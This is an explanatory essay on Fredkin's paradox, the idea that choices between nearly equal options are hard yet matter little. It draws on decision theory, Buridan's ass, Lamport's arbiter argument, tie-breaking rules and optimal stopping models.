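# Fredkin's Paradox: Why the Closest Choices Are the Hardest

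## What did Fredkin observe, and when is it true?

Fredkin's paradox is the observation that the closer two options are in appeal, the harder it is to choose between them, even though the choice matters less. A shopper decides quickly between a good pair of shoes and a bad one, but may dither over two good pairs, where a mistake would do little harm. The paradox belongs to decision theory and the psychology of choice. It resembles the older philosophical fable of Buridan's ass, in which a donkey starves between two identical piles of hay.

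The paradox is named after the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. His associate Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, published the observation in *The Society of Mind* (1986, p. 52), writing that "the more equally attractive two alternatives seem, the harder it can be to choose ...", even though, "to the same degree, the choice can only matter less." MIT CSAIL's *Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88* reports that Fredkin directed Project MAC, an MIT programme that developed ways for many users to share one computer, from 1971 to 1974.

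Fredkin's sentence is about difficulty, which can appear as doubt, error or a change of mind. It does not mention time. A very hard choice can still be quick, because someone may settle it at once by tossing a coin. The claim that close choices also have longer decision times, measured from meeting a choice to settling it, needs separate evidence.

### Minsky's use of the observation

On that page, in the section *Fashion and Style*, Minsky asks why people like so many things that have no apparent use, and why they defend these tastes with phrases that rule out any explanation. Part of the answer is that a choice may have no reason behind it on its own and still have good effects on a larger scale. Square and round legs hold up a chair equally well, but a familiar style makes furniture easier to recognise, while a room full of interesting objects would distract the people in it. A single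 car can use either side of the road, but many cars need to keep to the same side.

Minsky then proposes making each arbitrary choice the way one made it before. This policy saves mental work, especially where deciding is hardest. Fredkin's observation supports it, since following habit also risks least when a choice is hard because the options are close. So taste may rest on hidden rules that people use when their ordinary reasons cancel out.

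Minsky added that people should give up reasoning for rules of style only when they are fairly sure that more thought would waste time. He suggested that the slight guilt they feel about "just liking" a work of art may be a reminder not to stop thinking too soon. It is hard to be sure, because someone who has stopped comparing options can't tell whether the difference is small or they have missed a large one. Small mistakes also add up when a choice is repeated. Someone who buys the same lunch 200 times a year loses $200 in value if the café next door sells one worth a dollar more to them.

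On the following page Minsky applies the idea to personality, asking why people are tidy in general rather than tidy about some things and messy about others. He suggests that people adopt policies to avoid the effort of decisions they consider unimportant, and that others notice the resulting regularities and call them traits. People then try to behave as their friends expect, and they also use their image of themselves to predict what they will do. Minsky offers these as possible reasons and reports no experiments. Fredkin's observation could be true even if this account of character were wrong.

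### The arithmetic of a close choice

A simple model makes the paradox exact. Call the difference in worth, to the chooser, between the better option and the other one the value gap. Suppose the chooser cannot see the gap directly. Each comparison of the two options gives a reading of it that is right on average but noisy, with a standard deviation of $10, and the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Averaging n readings cuts the standard deviation to $10 divided by the square root of n. The average then points to the better option 95% of the time once the gap is 1.645 times as large as that reduced standard deviation, which gives

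n = (1.645 × 10 / gap)²

To have a 95% chance of picking the better option, the chooser needs about 3 comparisons when the gap is $10 and about 271 when it is $1. A coin toss picks the better option half the time, so raising the chance to 95% gains 45% of the gap on average, which is $4.50 for the $10 gap but only $0.45 for the $1 gap.

| Value gap | Comparisons needed to be right 95% of the time | Gain over a coin toss | Gain per comparison |
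|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 | $4.50 | $1.50 |
| $5 | 11 | $2.25 | 20 cents |
| $2 | 68 | $0.90 | 1.3 cents |
| $1 | 271 | $0.45 | 0.17 cents |

Halving the gap between two options quadruples the number of comparisons needed and halves the gain from choosing the better one, so the gain per comparison falls to about an eighth. The 95% target is arbitrary, and a lower one might be sensible when little depends on the result, but halving the gap quadruples the comparisons needed for any fixed target.

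Statisticians have known this law for a long time. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) study how many samples an agent needs to find the best of several uncertain options. They begin with two options, where the agent knows the two values but not which option has which. Write σ² for the variance of a sample, Δ for the gap between the values and δ for a small accepted chance of error. A test with a sample size fixed in advance needs roughly (8σ²/Δ²) × log(1/δ) samples. Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, needs on average about a quarter as many, but that number still grows with the inverse square of the gap. The savings also depend on knowing the two values beforehand. For normally distributed samples with unknown values, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that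 the two approaches need the same number of samples when δ is very small.

With more than two options, those nearly as good as the best one account for most of the samples needed to identify it. *A Positive Resolution of the Gap-Entropy Conjecture* (Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto, 2026) proves that the number of samples required grows with the sum of the inverse squared gaps between the best option and each of the others, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accepted error and on how the gaps are spread over different sizes. It also gives a method that works without advance knowledge of the gaps. This method needs additional samples, whose number grows slightly faster than the inverse square of the gap between the best and second-best options as that gap shrinks.

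Everyday choices seldom consist of repeated readings of one number, though, and closeness in value is only one source of difficulty. If a shop sells the same milk at $3.00 and at $3.05, the choice is easy even though the gap is tiny. To account for such cases, Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measure the ease of a comparison by dividing the value gap by the sum of the differences on each feature, weighted by importance. This ratio is 1, its maximum, when one option is at least as good on every feature, however small the gap. It falls when advantages on some features offset disadvantages on others.

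One of their illustrations uses three equally important features. An option scoring 10, 7 and 9 beats a second option scoring 3, 15 and 5 by a total of 26 to 23. A third option, scoring 3, 14 and 9, beats the second by the same total. The gap is 3 both times, but the feature differences add up to 19 in the first comparison and 5 in the second. The ratios of the gap to these sums are about 0.16 and 0.6, so the first comparison, which has larger trade-offs, should be harder.

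Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on goods with several features, lotteries and delayed payments. When people faced the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves if its trade-offs were the most severe than if they were the mildest. Nearness to indifference could not fully explain the pattern. So the first half of Fredkin's sentence holds when other things are equal. A choice gets harder if the gap between the options shrinks while the trade-offs stay the same size, but without trade-offs even a very small gap can be obvious.

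*Similarity and Decision Time in Preferential Choice* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2018) found that people took longer to choose between equally desirable items when the items were similar. This may well be compatible with Shubatt and Yang's result that similarity can make a choice easier. When two options have the same value, Shubatt and Yang's ratio is zero whatever the options' features, and there is no difference in value for similarity to make easier to see.

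### When a close choice can matter

The second half of the sentence, that the choice "can only matter less", is true of the value gap almost by definition, since a smaller gap means a smaller loss from taking the worse option. But Fredkin's condition is that the options *seem* equally attractive, which can happen because the chooser knows little about either. An apparent tie, in which the chooser's current estimates of two options are equal or nearly so, can hide a value gap of any size.

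Suppose an applicant knows two job offers only from short advertisements. One is worth $1,000 more than the other, and the applicant thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. The estimates tie, but picking at random yields $500 less on average than picking the better offer. Whether the applicant should investigate depends on the value of information, which is how much learning more before choosing would improve the expected outcome, and on the time and money it would take.

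In Northern Public Radio's *Why Hard Decisions Should Be Easy (But Aren't)*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo makes a related point with two bets, one that pays $5 if a quarter lands heads and one that pays $5 if a dime does. Their expected values are equal, but half the time only one of them pays. Lombrozo thinks this is why the paradox gives little comfort to people deciding between two cities or two medical treatments. The options look equally good now, but the lives that follow may not be. That seems to explain the discomfort, but it is a weaker reason to deliberate, because no amount of study reveals how a fair coin will land. A choice can matter a great deal even when thinking about it longer would not have helped. Further inquiry could help the applicant with two job offers, since a phone call might reveal the difference between them.

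The stakes can also be high when the gap between the options is small. Suppose two operations each give a patient a 90% chance of survival, with the same recovery afterwards. The patient's life is at risk, but the choice of operation doesn't affect their prospects, so the patient could choose based on the surgeon's schedule.

People resist treating grave choices this way. *Hard Choices, Fredkin's Paradox and is Ethics a Waste of Time?*, a 2018 post on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog, considers whether to give life-sustaining treatment to an extremely unwell child. It suggests that ethicists may be wasting their time on such cases if the cases are hard only because the outcomes are about equally good or bad. Few people would accept a coin toss there, and they have some reason not to. The two operations are close because they are alike. If treating the child and withholding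 treatment are close, it is because very large considerations on each side nearly cancel, and a modest error in weighing any of them would mean that the true gap is large. If two options are each worth about $100,000 and the chooser can judge each only to within 10%, the true gap may be as much as $20,000 even when the estimates agree exactly. The larger the considerations on both sides, the less the chooser can infer about the true gap from an apparent tie.

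### Options that are neither equal nor ranked

All of this assumes that there is a value gap, whether large, small or zero. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) doubts that there always is one. Chang considers choices, such as between careers or places to live, in which each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Chang argues that at least some of these choices would stay hard even with all the relevant information. The lack of a common unit of measurement does not explain the difficulty either, because people can rank things without one. A lifetime's achievement adds more to a life than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures both.

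Chang's main evidence is a test called the small-improvement argument. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither tastes better. The diner then tries the pie with whipped cream and prefers it to the plain pie. If the plain pie and the sorbet were exactly equal, the pie with cream would have to taste better than the sorbet. But the diner may reasonably judge that neither the pie with cream nor the sorbet tastes better. So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equal, even though the diner judges that neither is better. Chang chose an example about taste because the diner is the authority on how the desserts taste to them at that moment, so ignorance looks like a poor explanation of why the diner ranks neither dessert higher.

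Chang concludes that the desserts stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". There is a real difference between them, but it favours neither. If some options are on a par, Fredkin's paradox does not apply to them. Two careers on a par are not separated by a small gap in value, so the choice between them may matter a lot.

The usual reply is that the test detects uncertainty. If a diner can compare pie with sorbet only roughly, adding a spoonful of cream to the pie will not settle the choice, even if the two desserts were exactly equal before. Chang anticipates this and allows a bigger improvement, two dollops and a pinch of cinnamon, so that it clearly exceeds the diner's margin of error. But the relevant margin is the one for comparing pie with sorbet, which may be much wider than the margin for comparing a pie with the same pie plus cream. In Shubatt and Yang's terms,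 comparing the pie with and without cream involves no trade-offs and is as easy as a comparison can be, while comparing pie with sorbet requires weighing many differences of taste against one another. A diner with an ordinary ranking of the desserts, but only a rough sense of it, could therefore give exactly the answers that Chang describes.

Another form of the reply appeals to vagueness in the word "better". Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, argues that the test cannot distinguish options that cannot be compared from options for which "better than" is vague, as "bald" is vague for a man with thinning hair. Chang answers that if it were indeterminate which option is better, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, which hard choices do not seem to permit. This answer will persuade only those who already share that intuition. Philosophers have not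 settled whether everything of value can be ranked. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In Defense of Value Incomparability*, defend the possibility of unrankable options against Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl, who argue that no two things are incomparable in value.

The uncertainty reply seems to be the stronger explanation for desserts, but it is less obviously sufficient for a choice between two careers. A person may think about the careers for years and still be unable to choose, even if one of them starts to pay better. More thought or experience might help a chooser who is only unsure how the options rank. But if the options are on a par, the chooser may already know everything relevant. On Chang's view, the chooser can then commit to one option and so create a new reason for it.

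## How does it differ from Buridan's ass, and can a tie-breaking rule end the delay?

In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either, so it goes to neither and starves. The puzzle is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, though he may not have invented it. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, points to an older version by the Islamic philosopher al-Ghazali, who imagined a man facing two equally mouth-watering dates. Al-Ghazali concluded that people must be able to distinguish between two similar things.

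In Buridan's case, the two bales have exactly the same value. The ass has nothing left to learn about them and would lose nothing by choosing either. The puzzle is whether a chooser who acts on reasons can act at all when the reasons balance. Fredkin's observation covers options that differ slightly, where one is better but finding out which takes time and effort. A solution to Buridan's puzzle could therefore leave a shopper still unable to decide which of two similar pairs of shoes is better.

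One traditional response to Buridan's ass runs into Fredkin's paradox. Spinoza thought it irrational to regard two options as truly equal, and Leibniz held that some prevailing reason always prompts a choice. On this view, more reflection will eventually settle the matter. But the search takes longer as the gap shrinks, so someone who keeps looking for the difference between two cans of soup may put in far more time and effort than the difference justifies. Even if exact ties never occur, people need some way to act before they have found a preference.

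### Picking without preferring

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in their 1977 essay "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing among options, in which taking one is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". People pick when they have no preference between the options but take one anyway. In the standard example, a supermarket shopper who wants soup has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than the identical can beside it. Wanting soup is reason enough to take either. The ass likewise has a strong reason to eat, since standing still is much worse than eating either bale.

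Champagne objects that calling the shopper indifferent does not explain why they took the left-hand can, because indifference may come before an act but cannot prompt it. The social theorist Jon Elster explains the act by causes such as salience. Perhaps the left-hand can caught the shopper's eye. Champagne replies that this turns picking back into choosing. That seems wrong on the 1977 definition, which rules out a preference but not other causes. A can may catch someone's eye without their liking it any better.

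Real people may not stay indifferent for long. Society for Neuroscience's *Buridan's Donkey* (2018) describes a brain-imaging and eye-tracking study by Stefan Bode, Katharina Voigt and colleagues, in which people's preferences shifted while they were choosing between two equally attractive options. Earlier studies had suggested that people adjust their preferences afterwards, to feel more confident in their choice. So some decisions may begin as picking and end as choosing. Asking people later which option they preferred is therefore a poor test of whether they had a preference at the start.

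### Lamport's continuity argument

Even if the ass can pick without a preference, it may not pick in time. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that no chooser can guarantee that it will. His argument relies on an assumption from physics and makes none about reasons or preferences.

Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1 on a line, and the ass starts at a point x between them. Let Aₜ(x) be its position after time t.

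1. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1.
2. The ass is a physical system, so its position at time t varies continuously with its starting point. A small enough change in x makes only a small change in Aₜ(x).
3. A continuous quantity that goes from 0 to 1 passes through every value in between. Some starting point therefore leaves the ass halfway between the bales at time t.
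4. By continuity, all starting points close enough to that one also leave the ass short of both bales. There is a whole range of them.
5. The time t can have any length, including the time it takes to starve.

Lamport's general conclusion, Buridan's principle, is that a discrete decision based on a continuous range of inputs cannot be guaranteed within a fixed time. The argument does not need a tie. An ass that preferred the left bale would still have a point where it could get stuck, though that point might be to the right of the middle. The argument also does not give the width of the range of starting positions from which the ass would starve. Lamport takes the absence of starved asses as a sign that this range is too small for anyone to hit, even on purpose.

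Shorter deadlines are more dangerous. Suppose a driver stops at an unguarded railway crossing and then proceeds when it seems safe. If the driver arrives early enough, the car is on the far side when the train comes, and if the driver arrives after the train, the car is still on the near side. The car's position when the train comes varies continuously with the driver's arrival time, so for some arrival times the car is on the track. Lamport pictures the driver starting to cross, hesitating and switching between brake and accelerator. No one knows whether any real accident has happened this way, partly because investigators have not considered the possibility.

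People often propose a rule for undecided drivers, such as stopping whenever they cannot tell whether it is safe to cross. But the driver then has to decide whether they can tell, and some situations will be borderline for that question too. Changing the procedure does not help, because the proof assumes nothing about how the driver decides.

Others argue that random noise would end the delay, just as tiny vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge. Lamport accepts that noise may make it impossible to starve an ass deliberately. But if the ball lands near the edge by chance, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall, so noise does not rule out accidental starvation.

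A chooser can escape the problem by giving up either the deadline or the requirement to pick only one option. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop before reaching it and then take as long as necessary to choose left or right, though no one can guarantee when the car will move again. Someone torn between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each.

### The arbiter problem

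Computer engineers ran into the same problem with circuits called arbiters, which make a discrete decision, usually between 0 and 1, from a continuous input. When a device attached to a computer needs attention, it sets a signal called an interrupt flag, which the computer checks at every instruction. If it checks while the flag is changing, the arbiter may output a voltage that is neither 0 nor 1. If 0 volts represents a 0 and 5 volts represents a 1, for example, the wire might carry 2.5 volts. Some circuits treat that as a 0 and others as a 1, so the computer behaves unpredictably.

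Either answer from the arbiter would do, since it makes little difference whether the computer responds to the device after this instruction or the next one. The only difficulty is producing an answer in time. Engineers overlooked this problem for years because they did not believe that their circuits could produce a value halfway between 0 and 1. Lamport thinks some computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result.

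The usual remedy is to wait slightly longer. Designers can, for example, give the computer until the third following instruction to respond to the flag. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that the circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If that chance halved every nanosecond, 10 extra nanoseconds would make a failure about 1,000 times rarer, and 30 would make it about a billion times rarer. The chance of failure never reaches zero, but it soon becomes much smaller than the chance of another fault.

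Settling on either of two nearly equal options usually takes much less work than finding the better one. In the model of noisy comparisons, each halving of the gap quadruples the work of finding the better option, whereas a brief, fixed delay makes an arbiter a thousand times more reliable. A tie-breaking rule is useful because it removes the need to find the better option, even though it cannot guarantee an answer by a given moment.

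### Does the principle apply to people?

The proof extends to every system in which any input can change gradually into any other and the output varies continuously with the input. The outputs that count as a decision by the deadline fall into separate groups, such as "left" and "right", with a gap between them. As the input changes gradually from one that produces "left" to one that produces "right", the output must cross that gap, so some inputs leave the system undecided at the deadline.

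This reasoning does not depend on circuits, and it seems to apply equally to a job candidate who must choose between two answers before the next question. If so, people can never be certain of deciding in time, which may affect when they deserve blame. Someone who fails to call for help because they couldn't decide in time has not decided against calling. Indecision is a better excuse for omissions than for actions, since it more easily explains why someone did nothing than why they did something. But the proof doesn't establish how often decisions run over. It would hold whether one in a thousand did or one in a trillion, so the excuse would need independent evidence in any actual case.

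The main objection is that real choosers may not be continuous. Nerve cells either fire or stay silent, and some measurements in quantum physics have only discrete results. Lamport considers a device that reads the interrupt flag from the spin of an electron, which is always either up or down. To get a reading within a fixed time, the device must confine the electron to a limited region. The uncertainty principle then implies some chance that the electron moves so fast that it passes between the two detectors. This answers one proposed counterexample, but Lamport offers no general proof for quantum mechanics. A nerve cell's threshold is not a clear counterexample either, because a very steep continuous response looks just like a jump.

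Lamport concedes that no experiment of finite precision can establish continuity or show that a decision would take for ever. In practice, the principle means that a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. In circuits, a test designed to find an arbiter's sticking points can make one that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. There is no comparable demonstration for people. Lamport counts a long hesitation over ice-cream flavours as an instance of the principle, but a customer comparing flavours is probably looking for the better one, and would stop if a coin toss seemed good enough.

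### What tie-breaking rules save and risk

In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) judges strategies for simplifying choice by the burden of making decisions and the harm from the resulting errors, and argues that no strategy is best regardless of context. The balance between the two matters most to a bounded agent, a chooser whose time and computing power are limited and valuable. A rule that takes almost no effort to apply can still lead to harmful errors when the agent applies it many times.

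**Tossing a coin** ends the comparison and favours neither side. If two suppliers tie on 100 orders, each gets about 50. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) explains that standard decision theory permits any way of breaking a tie, random or not. The expected value of choosing randomly between two options lies between their separate values, so it cannot exceed that of the better one. Randomness can also help when an opponent is trying to predict the choice. A footballer who takes penalties to the left and right at random gives the goalkeeper no pattern to exploit.

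Randomness can also help a decision-maker who lacks memory. Icard imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs at empty junctions. At each one, there is a 10% chance that a police officer is watching. A fine costs 20 units, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, because the wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who cannot remember earlier junctions cannot follow that plan. For that driver, always stopping costs about 28.1 and never stopping about 71, but driving through each sign with a probability of 10% has an expected cost of about 27.4.

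Before tossing a coin, someone has to assign heads to one of the options. Using another coin for this raises the same problem, so at some point a person has to pick. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, therefore treats picking and randomizing as separate ways to act when reasons don't settle the choice, alongside deferring and judging. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Icard quotes, found it hard to accept that serious people would settle important decisions by chance. A coin also ignores any slight leaning the chooser already has. If that leaning is right 60% of the time and the options differ in value by 40 cents, following it gains 4 cents on average over a toss and takes no extra effort.

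**A fixed order**, such as taking the first suitable item on a list, needs no coin and lets others check the result. It doesn't have to make a person's preferences inconsistent. *A model of choice from lists (2006)* studies people whose choices depend on the order of the options. Suppose dividing a list into parts, choosing from each part and choosing among the winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. The options that win under at least one ordering then behave like the options tied for best in a stable ranking. The risk is bias towards whoever comes first. A supplier at the top of the list would get all 100 tied orders. If it knew the buyer treated price gaps under 50 cents as ties, it could also charge 49 cents more for an otherwise equal offer and still get every order.

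**Past practice**, the policy Minsky recommended, can save a person from looking at the alternatives. Sunstein's example is a commuter who takes the same route every day, although another would be better on some days. But an accidental first choice can last for years. Someone who always orders the same dish learns nothing about the rest of the menu, whereas an occasional random order might reveal a better dish. That information is worth more to a regular customer than to someone on a last visit.

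**A default** takes effect if the chooser does nothing, so it also saves the act of picking, but its value depends on what the default is. The ass's default is to stand still, which is the worst of its three options. A seller who sets the default gains from every customer who treats the alternatives as tied. A default escapes Buridan's principle only if it applies without exception. A driver who resolves always to wait for the train will wait even when it is an hour away. If the driver allows exceptions, they have to decide whether each case is one.

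**Splitting the difference** replaces a gamble with a certain but smaller loss. If one dessert is worth 40 cents more than another, and half of each is worth half as much, taking half of each loses 20 cents compared with the better dessert. A coin toss loses 40 cents half the time, so the average loss is the same. However, many options lose their value when divided. For example, a driver who could pass a tree on the left or the right will hit it by steering between the two paths.

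### Small losses and borderline ties

Suppose an agent treats any gap under $0.50 as a tie. If its estimates are right, it loses less than $0.50 on each choice, or less than $0.25 on average if it tosses a coin. But suppose it always accepts a swap when there is a tie. If it starts with an item worth $20 and is repeatedly offered one worth $0.40 less than the one it holds, then after ten swaps it has an item worth $16. It has lost $4 in total, although each swap lost it less than $0.50.

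Keeping the current item in a tie prevents this. The agent then swaps only for something at least $0.50 better, so the value of what it holds never falls. It may turn down an item worth $20.40, but it will accept one worth $20.80. Its item is always less than $0.50 short of the best offer so far. This protection applies to a single possession that the agent keeps or exchanges, but not to daily purchases, where a $0.40 shortfall recurs each day.

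Random choice can cause similar losses among options that the chooser cannot rank, even without errors of estimation. Take Chang's diner, who prefers apple pie with cream to plain pie but ranks neither above nor below lemon sorbet. The diner starts with the pie with cream and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap it for sorbet. If the swap happens, a second toss decides whether to swap the sorbet for plain pie. The diner has a one in four chance of ending up with plain pie, and one who then pays for cream is back at the start with less money. *Randomization vs. selection* shows that systematically randomizing between such options can produce a chain of monetary losses, which deliberate selection avoids. Randomizing costs nothing when the options are truly equal.

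All these rules assume that the agent can recognise a tie, but deciding whether two options are tied can itself be a close choice. The $0.50 rule treats a gap of $0.49 as a tie but not a gap of $0.51. If each comparison has a standard deviation of $10, as in the earlier model, telling a gap of $0.51 from one of $0.50 with 95% reliability takes about 2.7 million comparisons, as many as finding the better of two options that differ by one cent. An agent that insists on knowing whether the options are truly tied therefore faces the same delay that the rule was meant to end.

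The agent can avoid most of that work by applying the rule to its current estimate of the gap. Checking whether the estimate is below $0.50 is usually quick, and an error near the threshold costs little. If the true gap is $0.51, tossing a coin loses about 26 cents on average. But a poor estimate can make the options look tied when the gap is large, so the agent still has to decide how much effort to put into the estimate before applying the rule.

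## How long should an agent deliberate when two options look equal?

Further thought improves a choice only if it leads the agent to switch to a better option. Its value therefore depends on how far apart the options seem and on how wrong that impression might be. Suppose option A seems to be worth m dollars more than option B, with m negative if B seems better. Suppose also that the agent's uncertainty about the true gap follows a normal curve centred on m, with standard deviation s. An agent that would otherwise take the option that looks better gains, on average, this much from learning the true gap:

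s · φ(m/s) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/s)

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, which is about 0.399 when z is 0. Φ(z) is the chance that a number drawn from that distribution is below z. The formula gives the average gain from switching, where the gain is zero in cases in which the agent would not switch.

| Estimated gap (m) | Uncertainty (s) | Value of learning the true gap |
|---|---|---|
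| $0 | $10 | $3.99 |
| $10 | $10 | $0.83 |
| $0 | $0.10 | $0.04 |

An apparent tie can deserve a lot of thought or almost none, depending on what the agent still has to learn. Learning the true gap between two options that look equal is worth a hundred times as much to an agent that is uncertain by $10 as to one that is uncertain by 10 cents. With an uncertainty of $10, the options differ by about $8 on average, and an agent that picks at random takes the worse one half the time. If one option looks $10 better under the same uncertainty, there is still a 16% chance that the other is better, so learning more is worth something, but less than in the tie.

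In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the true difference in value is the same, because people start out less certain of what a house is worth to them. Only uncertainty that inquiry can remove counts towards s, so s is zero for Lombrozo's two coin bets.

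### What each comparison adds

The formula gives an upper limit, because inquiry seldom reveals the exact gap between the options. It also leaves out the downsides of inquiring. In *Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, Strzalecki (2023) lists two downsides of delay: the chooser could spend the time on something else, and has to wait longer to enjoy the chosen option. He weighs these against the information a chooser can gain, either from outside or from memory and introspection.

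Suppose the apparent tie has an uncertainty of $10 and comparisons are as noisy as in the earlier model, with a standard deviation of $10. The first comparison improves the expected outcome by $2.82, the second by 44 cents, the third by 20 cents, the fourth by 11 cents and the fifth by 7 cents. If each comparison costs 10 cents and the agent must fix the number in advance, it should make four. When the uncertainty is only 10 cents, even the first comparison is worth less than a tenth of a cent, so the agent should pick at once.

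Since the agent does not know whether the true gap is $1 or $10, it should plan on four comparisons in either case. If the gap is $1, a 95% chance of picking the better option would take 271 comparisons and cost $27.10.

An agent can do better still by deciding after each reading whether to take another. A third reading is probably a waste if the first two strongly favour one option, but it is more useful if they cancel out.

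### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe this kind of stopping with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence about the value gap accumulates until it reaches a boundary that triggers a choice. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the model grew out of Abraham Wald's sequential test, which cognitive scientists later applied to human choices and response times. It works as follows:

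1. A running total of evidence starts at zero.
2. The total moves by δ per second on average, where δ is the value gap, and noise adds a variance of α² per second.
3. The chooser takes one option if the total reaches b and the other if it reaches −b.

The mean decision time is

(b/δ) · tanh(bδ/α²)

where tanh is a function that is nearly equal to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. As the gap vanishes, the mean time rises to b²/α². The chance of taking the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2bδ/α²)).

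Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $10 per second and the boundaries are at plus and minus $50.

| Value gap | Mean decision time | Chance of taking the better option | Gain over a coin toss, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5.0 seconds | over 99.9% | $1.00 |
| $5 | 9.9 seconds | 99% | 25 cents |
| $2 | 19.0 seconds | 88% | 4 cents |
| $1 | 23.1 seconds | 73% | 1 cent |
| $0 | 25.0 seconds | (no better option) | nothing |

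The mean time levels off at 25 seconds because noise alone will eventually carry the total to a boundary. As the options get closer, a chooser with fixed boundaries takes longer and makes more errors. If the chooser instead insists on 95% accuracy, the error rate stays fixed but the decision time grows without limit.

A finite mean decision time does not guarantee that any single decision ends by a given time, which fits Buridan's principle. With a gap of zero, about one decision in 110 would take longer than 100 seconds, and about one in 15,000 longer than 200.

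The boundaries represent how much evidence the chooser demands. Moving them further apart makes decisions slower and more accurate. Under reasonable assumptions, fixed boundaries give the shortest average time for any chosen level of accuracy. But accuracy is worth less when the options are close, so a chooser who knew that the gap was only $1 would do better with boundaries much closer together. Choosers seldom know the size of the gap beforehand, though.

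### What long indecision reveals

Fudenberg and colleagues worked out the best rule for when an agent should stop deliberating if it receives noisy signals of each option's value and loses a fixed amount of utility every second. The rule depends on what the agent knows at the start about the difference between the two values.

Suppose an agent knows that one option is worth exactly $10 more than the other, but not which. Fixed boundaries are then optimal. If the evidence is still balanced after a minute, the agent can only conclude that noise has hidden the difference. The odds are still even, and learning the answer would still gain it $5 on average over guessing, so it should require as much evidence to choose as it did at the start.

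If the agent does not know the size of the gap, however, a long balance in the evidence suggests that the options are nearly equal, because a large gap would probably have shown by now. In the earlier example, the agent starts with an uncertainty of $10 about the gap. After 24 readings that average zero, the uncertainty falls to $2, and after 99 such readings it falls to $1. The value of learning the true gap falls from $3.99 to 80 cents and then to 40 cents.

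Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this second agent should stop as soon as its estimate of the gap exceeds a threshold that falls steadily towards zero. The agent should therefore wait for a clear lead early on, but accept a tiny one later.

The boundaries on the running total also close in, eventually at the rate 1/t, where t is the time spent so far. So doubling an already long time roughly halves the total needed to stop. For some costs and levels of noise, the boundaries widen before they narrow. The threshold for the estimated gap falls faster, at the rate 1/t², because the estimate is roughly the running total divided by the time. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the work, gives a simple approximation for late times. If the initial uncertainty is $10, the noise is $10 per second and each second costs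 10 cents, the threshold is about 63 cents after 19 seconds and 16 cents after 39.

An agent that must buy evidence in whole comparisons at 10 cents each also has a limit on how many are worth buying. Even if its estimates still tie exactly after 39 comparisons, it should stop and pick either option, because a 40th would improve the expected outcome by slightly less than the 10 cents it costs. The agent therefore spends at most $3.90 on deliberation.

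The threshold falls for two reasons. As evidence accumulates, each new piece changes the estimate less, and long indecision suggests that little is at stake. In a related problem that the statistician John Bather studied in 1962, the agent knows the value gap but not how informative its signals are, so only the first reason applies. The boundaries on the total still close, but more slowly, at the rate 1/√t.

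When boundaries close over time, slow decisions are less accurate than fast ones. In the example with a $1 gap, a decision made at the $50 boundary is right 73% of the time, however long it took, but one made after the boundary has closed to $10 is right 55% of the time. Even with fixed boundaries, fast decisions are more accurate when some choices are easier than others, because easy choices tend to end sooner. So a high error rate among slow decisions doesn't mean the chooser should have thought for longer.

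Some evidence suggests that people's boundaries do close. When Fudenberg and colleagues analysed food choices by 39 people, closing boundaries fitted significantly better than fixed ones for 36 of them. In a later experiment by Rahul Bhui, designed to match the theory more closely, closing boundaries again fitted better. Psychologists still debate whether boundaries close or whether something else produces similar behaviour, such as a growing sense of urgency that amplifies the evidence.

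Closing boundaries would not show that people stop at the best time. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that if the cost of time can vary freely during a decision, almost any boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing between two shirts may be wasting time or may have nothing better to do, and an observer can't tell which without knowing what those minutes were worth to that person.

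### Deciding how long to decide

Every stopping rule so far assumes the agent already knows the uncertainty and how much it loses by delaying, but estimating these also takes time. Futility Closet's *Fredkin's Paradox* (2021) links this difficulty to the psychologist Gary Klein's argument in "The Fiction of Optimization" (2001). Someone who wants to optimise must work out how much effort optimising will take, but "the subtask of determining this effort will itself take effort", and so on without end.

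In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, they could choose a method for deciding on it. Before that, they could choose how to select a method, and there is no obvious place to stop. Each added stage seems to improve on the previous one because it accounts for a cost that the previous one left out.

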